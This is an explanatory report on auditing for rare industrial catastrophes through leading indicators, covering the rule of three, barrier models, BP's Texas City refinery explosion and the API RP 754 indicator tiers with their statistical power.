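# Auditing for rare catastrophes through leading indicators

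## Leading indicators and the problem of rare disasters

A leading indicator is a measure meant to show that the risk of some harm is rising before the harm occurs. A lagging indicator counts harms or failures that have already occurred. Safety managers, regulators and auditors look for leading indicators especially for harms that are catastrophic and rare, such as a refinery explosion, an airliner crash, a reactor meltdown or, more recently, a catastrophe involving an advanced AI system. They track leaks, near misses, failed tests, overdue repairs or staff survey answers, and hope that these change with a risk they can't measure directly. An indicator's validity is the degree to which it changes with the risk it stands for.

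When harms are common, a company can count them directly and needs no substitute measure. One with 200 sprains and fractures a year can see fairly soon whether its new ladder rules are working. But if a disaster strikes one plant in a thousand each year, nearly all plants, even dangerous ones, have spotless records.

### What a clean record is worth

According to the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is at most about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) urged the rule on fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley.

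To derive the upper bound, let p be the chance of the event in one trial. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A refinery that has run for 20 years without an explosion has 20 clean site-years. Three divided by 20 is 0.15, so the record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 explosions a year, or about one every seven years. (The exact formula gives 14% rather than 15%.) Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 clean site-years. That is 3,000 years for a company with ten refineries, or 50 years for an industry with 600, though most of the plants would have changed substantially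 by then.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record. The true rate may be far lower, and the record can't show whether it is. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding each year has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without an explosion, and a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance has a 99.8% chance. The first plant is a hundred times as dangerous, but most likely neither will explode in that time. When Eypasch applied the rule to published surgical series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel, the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant from trial to trial, so it can understate the risk at a plant whose pipes corrode and whose experienced operators retire.

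A single accident doesn't show that safety has deteriorated either, if years can pass without one. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this point in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), where he also described a "zoom effect". A regulator can compute a fatality rate for a whole industry and try to lower it, but the same rate is meaningless at a single site, where many years may pass without a death. A site's managers and auditors therefore have to find something that happens more often to measure.

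### Barriers, pathways and precursor events

The usual explanation of why more frequent events should be related to a disaster rests on a picture that the psychologist James Reason set out for doctors in *Human error* (2000). High-technology systems have many layers of defence. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some depend on people, such as pilots and control-room operators, and others consist of procedures. Each layer is a barrier, meaning any equipment, procedure or check that stops a hazard from becoming a disaster. Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. A disaster happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard passes through them all.

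A hazard pathway is the chain of steps that would lead to one particular kind of disaster. A refinery has several. The pathways to a fire at an overfilled tank and a toxic release from a corroded pipe run through different barriers, so evidence that the first is well controlled may provide no information about the second.

A precursor event gets past some, but not all, of the barriers to a disaster. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) gives the example of a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in the mid-1990s. The break injured nobody, because the workers happened to be at lunch. Corcoran would class this as a near miss, meaning a precursor in which only something minor or flimsy prevented a disaster.

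A hypothetical example shows why precursors are worth counting. Suppose a storage tank comes close to overfilling 100 times a year. Four barriers stand between that and a fire: an operator who watches the level, an alarm, an automatic cut-off valve, and precautions that keep sparks away from a spill. Each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others. On average, then, ten events a year get past the operator, one a year also gets past the alarm, and there is a spill every ten years and a fire every hundred. Fires are too rare for the site to estimate its fire rate from them, but within months it can count the events that get past the operator. If the alarm deteriorates until it fails three times in ten, the events that get past both operator and alarm rise from one a year to three and the risk of fire also triples, so the precursor count has high validity in this case.

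That result depends on assumptions that don't hold in real plants. Reason stressed what he called latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system, such as understaffing, time pressure and alarms that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years. One cut to a maintenance budget can weaken both the alarm and the valve, making fires more likely than the multiplication suggests. Precursor data can help expose this link. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that if two failures tend to occur together, precursors involving both will turn up more often than a model that treats them as independent predicts. A decline in the last barrier is a worse problem. If the precautions against sparks lapse, the risk of fire rises, but the counts of missed levels, failed alarms and spills don't change.

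Organisations also differ in which events they record. Some, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserve the word "precursor" for events above a set level of severity, while others collect every small defect and sort them afterwards. The National Academy of Engineering's committee said that a high threshold misses dangerous events that nobody anticipated, while a low one overwhelms analysts with false alarms. It added that for new technologies, or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis, it may be impossible to define precisely what to report.

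### An indicator for each barrier

If any barrier can decay while the others hold, it makes sense to watch each important one separately. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a method for doing this at chemical plants and other hazardous sites. The method starts from what can go wrong at the site and what would cause it. Managers then list the barriers against each scenario, define success for each barrier, and give it both a lagging and a leading indicator. For example, inspection and maintenance are meant to keep safety-critical equipment from wearing out. The lagging indicator is the number of breakdowns through wear, and the leading indicator is the percentage of that equipment inspected on schedule. Management, not the person responsible for the inspections, decides how large a shortfall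 should set off a warning.

HSE calls the pairing "dual assurance", and it also serves as a rough test of validity. If the leading indicators look poor while the lagging one looks fine, HSE concludes that the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters. For example, a company might count completed induction courses when safety depends on competence in one specific task. If the leading indicators are on target but failures continue, the barrier itself probably doesn't work. This check is sensible, but it only compares an indicator with the failures of a single barrier. It doesn't show whether those failures track the risk of disaster, and stronger methods of validation face the same shortage of disasters.

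### Which hazard, and which kind of measure

Hopkins's article examined HSE's guide together with the report of the Baker panel, which reviewed BP's US refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City, a site with very low injury rates. Hopkins found that discussions of indicators kept running two distinctions together. One is between leading and lagging. The other is between personal safety, the protection of individual workers from falls, vehicle accidents and similar hazards of ordinary work, and process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from what a plant processes. Hopkins printed the resulting grid with its cells empty, but the article supplies an example for each. ("Loss of containment" is the industry's term for an unplanned release of material from the pipes or vessels meant to hold it.)

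| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Timeliness of safety audits | Injury and fatality rates |
| Process safety | Share of equipment overdue for inspection | Fires, explosions and losses of containment |

Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal safety hazards, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company handles those hazards. Before it exploded, Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable record on injuries causing lost working time, but it was managing its major hazards badly. Hopkins remarks that nobody in the airline industry treats an airline's staff injury rate as a measure of air safety.

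The Baker panel at one point blamed BP's troubles on its reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins argued convincingly that this was the wrong diagnosis. BP's count of injuries that kept people off work was misleading because it measured personal safety, and a leading indicator of personal safety would have been just as misleading. An indicator of the wrong hazard can improve for years while the risk of disaster grows. The panel's own main proposal was itself a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries.

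Hopkins distinguished three kinds of measure, A, B and C, in place of the labels "leading" and "lagging". All three appear in HSE's guide, which labels them in three inconsistent ways, depending on whether one follows its formal definition, most of its examples, or its remark that leading indicators measure inputs and lagging indicators measure outcomes.

| Kind of measure | Example | By definition | By most examples | By input or outcome |
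|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety activity done | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading | Leading |
| B: failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C: failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in operation | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Hopkins concluded that the label matters little as long as the measure shows how well the controls on the hazard are working. The argument continued for years, and Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, reviewed more than 20 contributions to it. Mazri found that people drew the line between leading and lagging in three places: at an event such as a leak, at the state of a barrier, or at any change in the organisation that affects its vulnerability. Mazri argues that the same number can be leading for one part of a company and lagging for another. The terms are still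 usable if we name the harm each time, as when we call a count of leaks a lagging indicator of leaks and a leading indicator of explosions.

The three kinds do differ in how much they reveal. A plant can fall behind on its alarm tests while every alarm works, or test on time and find many alarms dead, so A alone is weak evidence about the state of the alarms. B measures that state. C goes further, because a failure in use means that a real hazard has already got through a barrier. Hopkins therefore advised using failures in use wherever they are frequent enough to give a rate. Where they aren't, the auditor should move up the chain of causes towards tests and activities, but only until there are events that can be counted. Each step up adds assumptions, such as that the scheduled test finds the fault and that somebody then repairs it. Hopkins gave the example of the Chinese coal industry,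 where by his figure well over 10,000 miners were dying each year. An increase in safety audits there would not show that safety had improved if the deaths continued at the same rate.

HSE's position is closer to this one than its emphasis suggests. In its guide, HSE complains that too many organisations rely on failure data and so learn of a weakness only after something has gone wrong. But its lagging indicators needn't involve an injury or even a leak, only the failure of an important control. HSE also says that often only chance determines whether a failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome, which is a good reason to count failures whatever they led to.

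This doesn't support the common belief that small accidents in general predict big ones. Corcoran, citing "anecdotal experience", puts the ratio between one level of severity and the next at about ten. Mazri traces the idea to research on workplace injuries and says that no one has ever proved such a relationship for process safety. In the invented tank example, the ratio of ten came from the assumed failure rates of the barriers, so barriers with other failure rates would give a different ratio. Some small accidents, such as a sprained ankle, aren't on the pathway to a tank fire at all. Other events are on the pathway but are too unusual to track as a statistic. Before the Longford explosion, the plant had an unusual cold-temperature incident. It would have been useless as an indicator, but Hopkins thinks the plant's managers should have treated it as a warning.

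Hopkins wanted companies to tie senior managers' pay to process safety indicators, because an indicator has no effect unless someone is accountable for it. But tying pay to an indicator gives managers a reason to improve the indicator without reducing the risk. Measures of activity are the most vulnerable to this. A manager can, in good conscience, close more audit recommendations by closing them carelessly, or train more people by shortening the course. Hopkins argued that understating a rate of equipment failure at least requires some dishonesty.

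That may overrate failure counts. The Baker panel used a list of nine items to define a refinery fire, including soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, and a second list of fires to exclude, such as one in an office rubbish bin. Definitions like these leave room for judgement, and soot inside a tower is counted only if someone looks for it. The count can therefore fall without any drop in fires if fewer people record them.

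## Texas City, 2005: record-low injury rates before a refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The safety measure BP watched most closely was the rate of recorded injuries, and the site's rate had been about a third of the industry average. The fullest account of the accident is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's staff reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews, so we know a good deal about which figures BP's managers saw and how they responded.

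### The overfilled tower

After a maintenance shutdown, operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into the unit's 170-foot distillation tower while the valve that should have let liquid out stayed closed. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control-room display showed 7.9 feet because the level sensor's calibration was wrong for that liquid at that temperature. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to see through.

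The liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side. Its weight forced open three relief valves, which emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air. BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had both passed up chances to connect this 1950s-design system to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

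### Two sets of numbers

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery showed the visiting head of the company's refining and marketing business a "best ever" recordable injury rate. This rate is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, counted under the rules of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, one before the visit and two after it. OSHA's rate excludes deaths, while the Chemical Safety Board notes that BP's own version counted a death as one injury. The three deaths made almost no difference to the figure under either method.

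BP also kept figures on fires, leaks and overdue repairs. Some come from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. BP set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging.

| What BP rewarded | What BP recorded but did not manage |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate: "best ever" in July 2004 | Losses of containment: 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003, 607 in 2004 |
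| Cost reduction: half of the site's bonus score | Losses from process accidents: $136 million by August 2004, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries |
| Days lost to injury and vehicle accidents: in managers' contracts | Actions from incident investigations closed by the end of 2004: 33% |
| | Process safety actions closed: 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 |

Better reporting could account for some of the 52% rise in losses of containment, since the figure counts only reported leaks. It seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the site's own safety plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences. The plant also seemed to be in poor condition, ranking 79th of 82 refineries in the country in 2004 for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

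By contrast, the number of overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, according to the Baker panel. The size of the fall is doubtful because the kinds of equipment included in the total changed from year to year. Still, a manager who followed only this leading indicator would have thought the refinery much safer than before, while its leaks were increasing.

### The bonus formula

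Most of the workforce shared in a bonus called the Variable Pay Plan, which executives in London approved. Cost measures made up half of the plan's score and safety made up a tenth. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Senior managers had individual contracts in which health, safety and environmental measures usually carried less than 20% of the weight. The contracts' safety measures were deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, and none covered process safety.

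Reported injuries fell to a very low level, even though a tenth of a bonus seems too small to change much. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins suggests that the bonus worked partly as praise for doing well. He thinks it could influence the most senior executives only through their pride and reputation, because their shares were worth far more than any safety bonus.

Some of the improvement in the refinery's injury rate may have been a decline in reporting. After a fire in March 2004 that caused $30 million of damage, BP's own investigators concluded that incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". The published figures don't distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in reporting.

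The figures for process safety actions give a rough before-and-after test of how tying pay to an indicator affects it. These actions are the repairs, reviews and other fixes that follow from hazard studies, audits and investigations. Closing them counted towards the bonus until 2003. In 2002 the site closed 95% of them, above its target of 90%. By 2004 the figure was 79%, and the refinery's process safety manager said the decline began when the measure was removed from the bonus formula.

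Removing the measure from the formula plausibly caused the fall, but this is one site over two years in which managers were also under orders to cut costs. The 95% may not have represented better safety, either. Consultants later described a habit at the refinery of ticking boxes and then forgetting the risk. In the separate system for maintenance jobs, staff could close an order without having done the work. While people earned money for closing actions, they had an incentive to close them carelessly as well as an incentive to do the repairs. Removing the measure weakened both incentives.

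### What the auditors and consultants reported

BP received repeated warnings that the refinery was dangerous. In 2002 the site's new director thought the plant was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team judged personal safety excellent but considered the condition of the equipment one of the site's biggest problems. They feared a major accident because there had been more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. (That is far below the 399 losses of containment in 2002 alone, so the two counts almost certainly used different definitions.) A follow-up study later that year traced the decline to a decade of falling maintenance budgets.

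In September 2003 auditors checked the site against BP's company-wide safety policy and judged its infrastructure and equipment to be in poor condition. Safety actions stayed overdue without anyone stepping in, and managers spent the money they had rather than asking for what the risks required. Personal safety was again strong. The site's leader was disappointed because many of the findings had come up before. BP formally responded to the equipment finding by citing measures in the 2005 budget, which was more than a year away.

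A team from other BP sites spent a week auditing process safety in March 2004. They found that many relief valves lacked calculations showing they were large enough, and that the refinery had known this for about ten years. A fifth of open actions were overdue. Staff were still changing the plant before safety reviews of those changes were complete.

In the same month, BP's internal auditors in London summarised 35 audits from across the company. The most common problem, found in 28 business units, was weak leadership and accountability for safety. The auditors also concluded that business units did not understand or address major hazards. In response, the head of refining and marketing told his managers to review vehicle safety and "control of work", which covers tasks such as lifting loads and working at heights. This response focused on personal safety instead of major hazards, and managers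 at Texas City turned it into a drive to enforce rules and punish people who broke them.

In late 2004 the site's leader commissioned a consulting firm, Telos, to study its safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Its consultants reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought that managers worried about seat belts and neglected the danger of an explosion. Telos suggested that this was because injuries counted for or against managers during their time in the job, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might appear under a successor.

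The site's leaders accepted these findings in full. In February 2005 they presented the findings to senior refining executives, along with the site's poor record of completing process safety actions. That month the refinery's safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the site's leader summarised the Telos report for supervisors. In the same message he told them that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever" and thanked them for efforts that had led a BP vice-president to raise everyone's bonus.

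The teams that audited process safety in 2001 and 2004 looked mainly at management systems and did little to check what people did in the plant. Neither team made a finding about the unit that exploded. The Baker panel notes that the refinery's 2003 list of its 80 top major-accident risks included neither that unit nor any blowdown drum.

### Wrong measures or no action

The usual lesson from Texas City, that BP measured the wrong thing, is largely right about the figures that reached the top of the company. In 2003 BP's central safety staff told a committee of the board that they would start tracking overdue inspections and losses of containment. The Baker panel found that their next annual report contained neither. Managers also combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, which hid trends at individual sites.

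BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. Those rates did not measure the risk of an explosion.

This explanation fails further down the company, because the refinery's managers had the leak counts, the closure rates, the audits and the Telos report. Several layers of executives above them had seen much of the same evidence. Yet in late 2004 BP's refining leadership asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the site's leader got less than half of it reversed. BP had spent a third more on maintenance at Texas City in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

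On this evidence, BP's failure to act was larger than its failure to measure. Giving the board better figures would have removed an excuse for inaction, but it would not have provided the money to act or tied anyone's pay to preventing explosions.

The third failure, which the usual lesson misses, was that nobody was counting the precursors to this particular accident. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level sensor in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers stored the readings, but operators didn't report them and managers didn't look at them. A program meant to alert managers when equipment left its safe limits was not fully working.

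Flammable material had also escaped through the blowdown system eight times. BP's databases had no record of three of these releases and listed the other five as environmental releases. Only two of the eight led to a safety investigation. An earlier safety review had dismissed overfilling of the tower as not credible because the level sensor and alarm would prevent it, yet neither instrument was on the refinery's list of critical equipment.

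A well-managed leak count would have shown BP that the refinery was in bad shape, but would not have identified the tower as the danger. The evidence for using leak counts as a warning sign is thin. Texas City reported far more leaks than BP's other American refineries, where the highest count in 2005 was 99, at Toledo in Ohio. But it was also BP's largest and most complex American refinery, and the counts are not adjusted for size. A single explosion also can't establish that refineries with more leaks explode more often.

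### The accident triangle

Managers trust injury rates partly because of a diagram. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the tip, and many concluded that preventing small accidents of any sort would also reduce the number of major injuries.

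According to Hopkins, the safety researcher Andrew Hale argued in 2001 that many commentators had misread the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors to major ones. Heinrich's ratio compared the outcomes of similar accidents. Someone who slips on a wet floor usually gets up unhurt but occasionally breaks a hip. A count of slips therefore helps predict broken hips, but not whether a distillation tower will overflow, because overflows have different causes and different barriers.

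Hale's point allows for a triangle within each hazard pathway. The tower's triangle had startups with too much liquid at the base, releases from the blowdown stack in the middle, and the explosion at the tip. Nobody could calculate a reliable ratio from a single explosion, but the events at the lower levels were on the same pathway and frequent enough to act on.

OSHA had used injury rates much as BP had. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA acknowledged that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded accidents than the rest of manufacturing. It promised to consider catastrophic risk when choosing where to inspect. But the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had continued to focus on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections at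 oil refineries.

### The panel's remedies, and the trouble with paying for them

In its ten recommendations, the Baker panel asked BP to adopt a set of leading and lagging indicators within six months and to reassess each one at least every two years. It thought a long search for perfect indicators would do more harm than good. The first indicator was to be BP's combined count of process incidents, turned into an index in which a death counts as ten. BP would divide the total by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000, which gives a rate per 100 workers a year. In the panel's example, a plant with 400 workers, 800,000 hours worked and a total of 32 scores 32 ÷ 800,000 × 200,000 = 8.

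The index is easy to calculate but crude. A short circuit in a switch and a release of 2,000 pounds of flammable material each add one to the total. A refinery could therefore improve its score by fixing switches even if its large releases became more frequent.

Other recommendations dealt more directly with BP's failure to act. The panel asked for audits that check what happens in the plant as well as what the management system requires. It said auditors should have enough time to do this, and that BP should periodically use auditors from outside the company. It also recommended that people independent of the refinery verify that repairs are complete, and that an independent monitor update BP's board on progress in public reports every year for at least five years.

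Hopkins corrected the panel by pointing out that BP's injury rate failed because it measured the wrong hazard, not because it was lagging. This matters in practice because a company that accepts the panel's wording will look for leading indicators of any kind. After the explosion BP adopted three: overdue inspections and tests, completed risk assessments, and closed recommendations from those assessments. All three show whether people carried out a task (Hopkins's type A), not whether the equipment worked.

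Such counts can be misleading. BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington state reported almost no overdue inspections for years, but the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes overdue there. Test results can also mislead. At Texas City, technicians often tested the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum by pushing its float up with a rod. This showed that the alarm would sound if the float rose, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the method hid damage to the float itself. That damage probably kept the alarm silent on the day of the explosion.

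The panel also wanted process safety to determine a significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay, and of other workers' bonuses. Hopkins supported the principle but thought the panel was unaware of how easily managers can inflate counts of activity. This criticism is a little harsh, because the panel quoted a similar warning about injury rates, which said that companies may "manage the numbers" instead of the process, though it didn't apply the warning to its own pay proposals.

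Hopkins would still use activity counts. When one looks poor, he advises managers to find out why before they penalise anyone, because the people responsible may lack the staff to do the job. For senior managers, he prefers goals that fit what each one controls. A personnel manager has little influence over gas leaks but can make sure that safety-critical jobs are filled. A finance manager could have goals too, since investigators of major accidents often find that cost cutting played a part. A superior can judge performance against these goals without reducing it to a number.

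This approach suits Texas City better than a site-wide index would, because some of the most damaging decisions there were budget decisions by executives above the refinery. The panel's proposal for ordinary workers' bonuses is the riskier half of its plan, because those workers notice and report small fires and leaks, and each report could reduce their own and their colleagues' bonuses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, records that 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations are closed, including one that led to an industry standard for process safety indicators. In the remaining one, the Board asks OSHA to require companies to review the safety effects of mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts before making them. No indicator can substitute for that review, and of all the recommendations, this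 one comes closest to addressing the reasons BP's managers didn't act on what they knew.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion and fire killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. The Chemical Safety Board investigated this accident too, and found that both companies had focused on injury rates and paid too little attention to major hazards, as BP had done at Texas City. On the day of the blowout, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, in part to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

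## The refining industry's four-tier indicator standard

On 22 April 2010, two days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, published a standard for measuring process safety at refineries and petrochemical plants. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had asked API and the United Steelworkers union for such a standard in 2007 because of the Texas City explosion. The standard, Recommended Practice 754, is voluntary, but refiners with 94% of US capacity reported under it for 2025. The first edition, API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), says the standard is expected to improve safety but that "the actual results can only be determined through its use".

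### The four tiers

API arranges the indicators in a pyramid, with the worst events, tier 1, at the top. The table follows the account that API (2012) gave CSB. The cost thresholds come from the 2016 edition of the standard, as listed in *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS).

| Tier | What counts | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release that kills someone, keeps a worker off work, forces a community to evacuate, or exceeds a set quantity within an hour; a fire or explosion costing at least $100,000 | The public, yearly |
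| 2 | Lesser events: a recordable injury, a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000, a smaller release | The public, yearly |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems: exceeding a safe operating limit, setting off a safety system, failing an inspection, a still smaller leak | The site's workers; others if the site chooses |
| 4 | Management and discipline: safety actions closed, training finished, equipment checks done and their results | The site's workers; others if the site chooses |

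In Hopkins's terms, tier 3 mixes failures in use with failures found by testing, and tier 4 consists mostly of safety activity. In tier 1, a steam burn that keeps one worker off work for a day and an explosion that kills 15 people each count as one event. Since the 2021 edition, companies have also had to report a severity weight for each tier 1 event.

To compare sites of different sizes, companies convert tier 1 and 2 counts into rates per 200,000 hours worked, as in the Baker panel's index. A refinery with 2,000 workers and two tier 1 events in a year has a tier 1 rate of 0.1. The rates include contractors' hours and accidents, which the CSB welcomed because contractors can make up half the workforce.

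A questioner at CSB's public hearing on the standard in July 2012 raised a flaw in dividing by hours worked. If one plant does by hand what another has automated, and has twice as many accidents over three times the hours, its accident rate is a third lower than the automated plant's.

The pyramid also rests on the assumption that minor events can predict serious ones. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) wrote that more frequent minor events might indicate "that a higher-consequence event is imminent". Hale's objection to the accident triangle applies here too. A rise in small leaks at one unit can be a sign of a large leak to come there, but a pyramid for a whole refinery combines events from many hazard pathways.

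### What the definitions leave out

At the hearing, Kim Nibarger of the Steelworkers gave examples from companies' own records of events that they didn't have to report in tier 1 or 2 (Nibarger 2012, in *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics*). A pump motor fire shut down a whole unit, and the new motor alone cost over $200,000, but no hydrocarbon escaped. A feed line leaked 773 pounds of hydrocarbon over 24 hours, too slowly to count under the one-hour rule. In April and May 2010, the Texas City refinery sent 513,793 pounds of hydrocarbons to its flare over 40 days, which didn't count because the flare burned them as designed.

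The union argued that a flare or relief system is the last line of defence and that material reaches it only after other barriers have failed, which is a good reason to count releases to it as precursors. API also had a point, because treating flaring like a spill would penalise a plant for having the equipment that BP had failed to install at Texas City. Tier 3 is a sensible place for these events, except that the refinery doesn't have to disclose them to anyone outside.

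Bill Hoyle of the CSB told the hearing that the standard would not have counted the eight earlier releases from the Texas City blowdown stack, because they went to a device designed to receive them. He may have overstated this, since the standard does count some discharges from relief valves, including those that carry liquid out or end up somewhere unsafe. A few of the eight might have qualified.

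### The drafting committee

The union had left the drafting committee on 4 August 2009. *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API* (Dittrick, 2009) reported that the union's vice-president, Gary Beevers, complained that 22 oil companies had one vote each, while the workers' unions had three in total. He also said API had excluded environmental and public interest groups. The union wanted refiners to report all safety failures publicly. API replied that the union was trying to silence other members of the committee and was making demands tied to its national bargaining with the industry.

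According to Nibarger, an early draft warned that transparency could be "counterproductive at national level (name & shame)". The committee finished the standard without the union. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it, and nobody appealed. ANSI checks whether a committee followed its procedures and does not judge the technical content.

In 2012 CSB largely sided with the union about the committee. The Board found in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that industry had far too much weight even before the union left, that the committee had no experts in statistics or epidemiology, and that the standard "entirely fails to address" whether its indicators had enough statistical power. Even so, the Board voted two to one to rate API's response acceptable so far, and kept the recommendation open, hoping that a revision due in 2013 would fix these problems.

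### How long one refinery would have to wait

CSB hired a statistician from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to estimate statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real change, for tier 1 and 2 events. Gomez (2012) presented the results in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*. A refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two tier 1 events a year. About 80% of US refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees, assuming that half of their workers were contractors. Many sites could not detect a change in their event rate smaller than a doubling.

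If events happen independently at a steady average rate of m a year, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events in a year as e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!. A site that averages 1.5 events a year will have none in 22% of years and three or more in 19% of years, even if its safety doesn't change. If it halves its rate to 0.75, it will still have at least one event in 53% of years.

Now suppose the site compares T years before a safety programme with T years after it. If the programme did nothing, each event is equally likely to fall in either period. If it halved the rate, two-thirds of the events should fall in the first period, since 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.75) = 2/3. The site therefore has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of events it needs is roughly

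n = [1.645 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.842 × √(2/3 × 1/3)]² ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)² ≈ 53.5

where 1.645 is the normal-distribution value for the 5% risk and 0.842 the value for 80% power. The site expects 1.5T + 0.75T = 2.25T events over the two periods, so T = 53.5 ÷ 2.25, or about 24 years before the programme and 24 after. (An exact calculation adds a year or two.)

An auditor will usually care more about deterioration. If the rate doubles from 1.5 to 3 events a year, the same method needs about 12 years of data on each side of the change to detect it, so CSB's remark that sites could detect a doubling was optimistic. Tier 2 events are more than twice as common as tier 1 events, and including them cuts the time needed to detect a halving from 24 years to about seven, assuming the programme halves both kinds of event.

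### What pooling gains and loses

Fifty such sites would together have 75 tier 1 events a year. If all 50 halved their rates, the change could be detected in their combined count with under six months of data on each side of it. The group could detect a fall of about 37% by comparing one full year with the next, and a fall of about 17% by comparing one five-year period with the next. CSB accepted that the top two tiers could work as an industry-wide measure, provided that the companies reporting were representative.

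The pooled count is nearly useless for finding a dangerous refinery. If one site's rate doubles while the other 49 stay the same, the expected total rises only from 75 to 76.5, while chance alone typically moves it by about √75, or nearly nine events, from year to year. BP's managers hid trends at individual refineries in the same way by combining their figures, and a national average hides them on a larger scale.

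### The published counts

API publishes totals for US refineries each year. The table shows some of them, with rates per 200,000 hours worked.

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2013 | 80 | 100 | 0.0711 | 315 | 0.2240 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 260 | 0.1695 |
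| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |

(For tier 2 in 2011, API's own table has 0.2861, but the 0.2681 in its chart fits the hours worked.)

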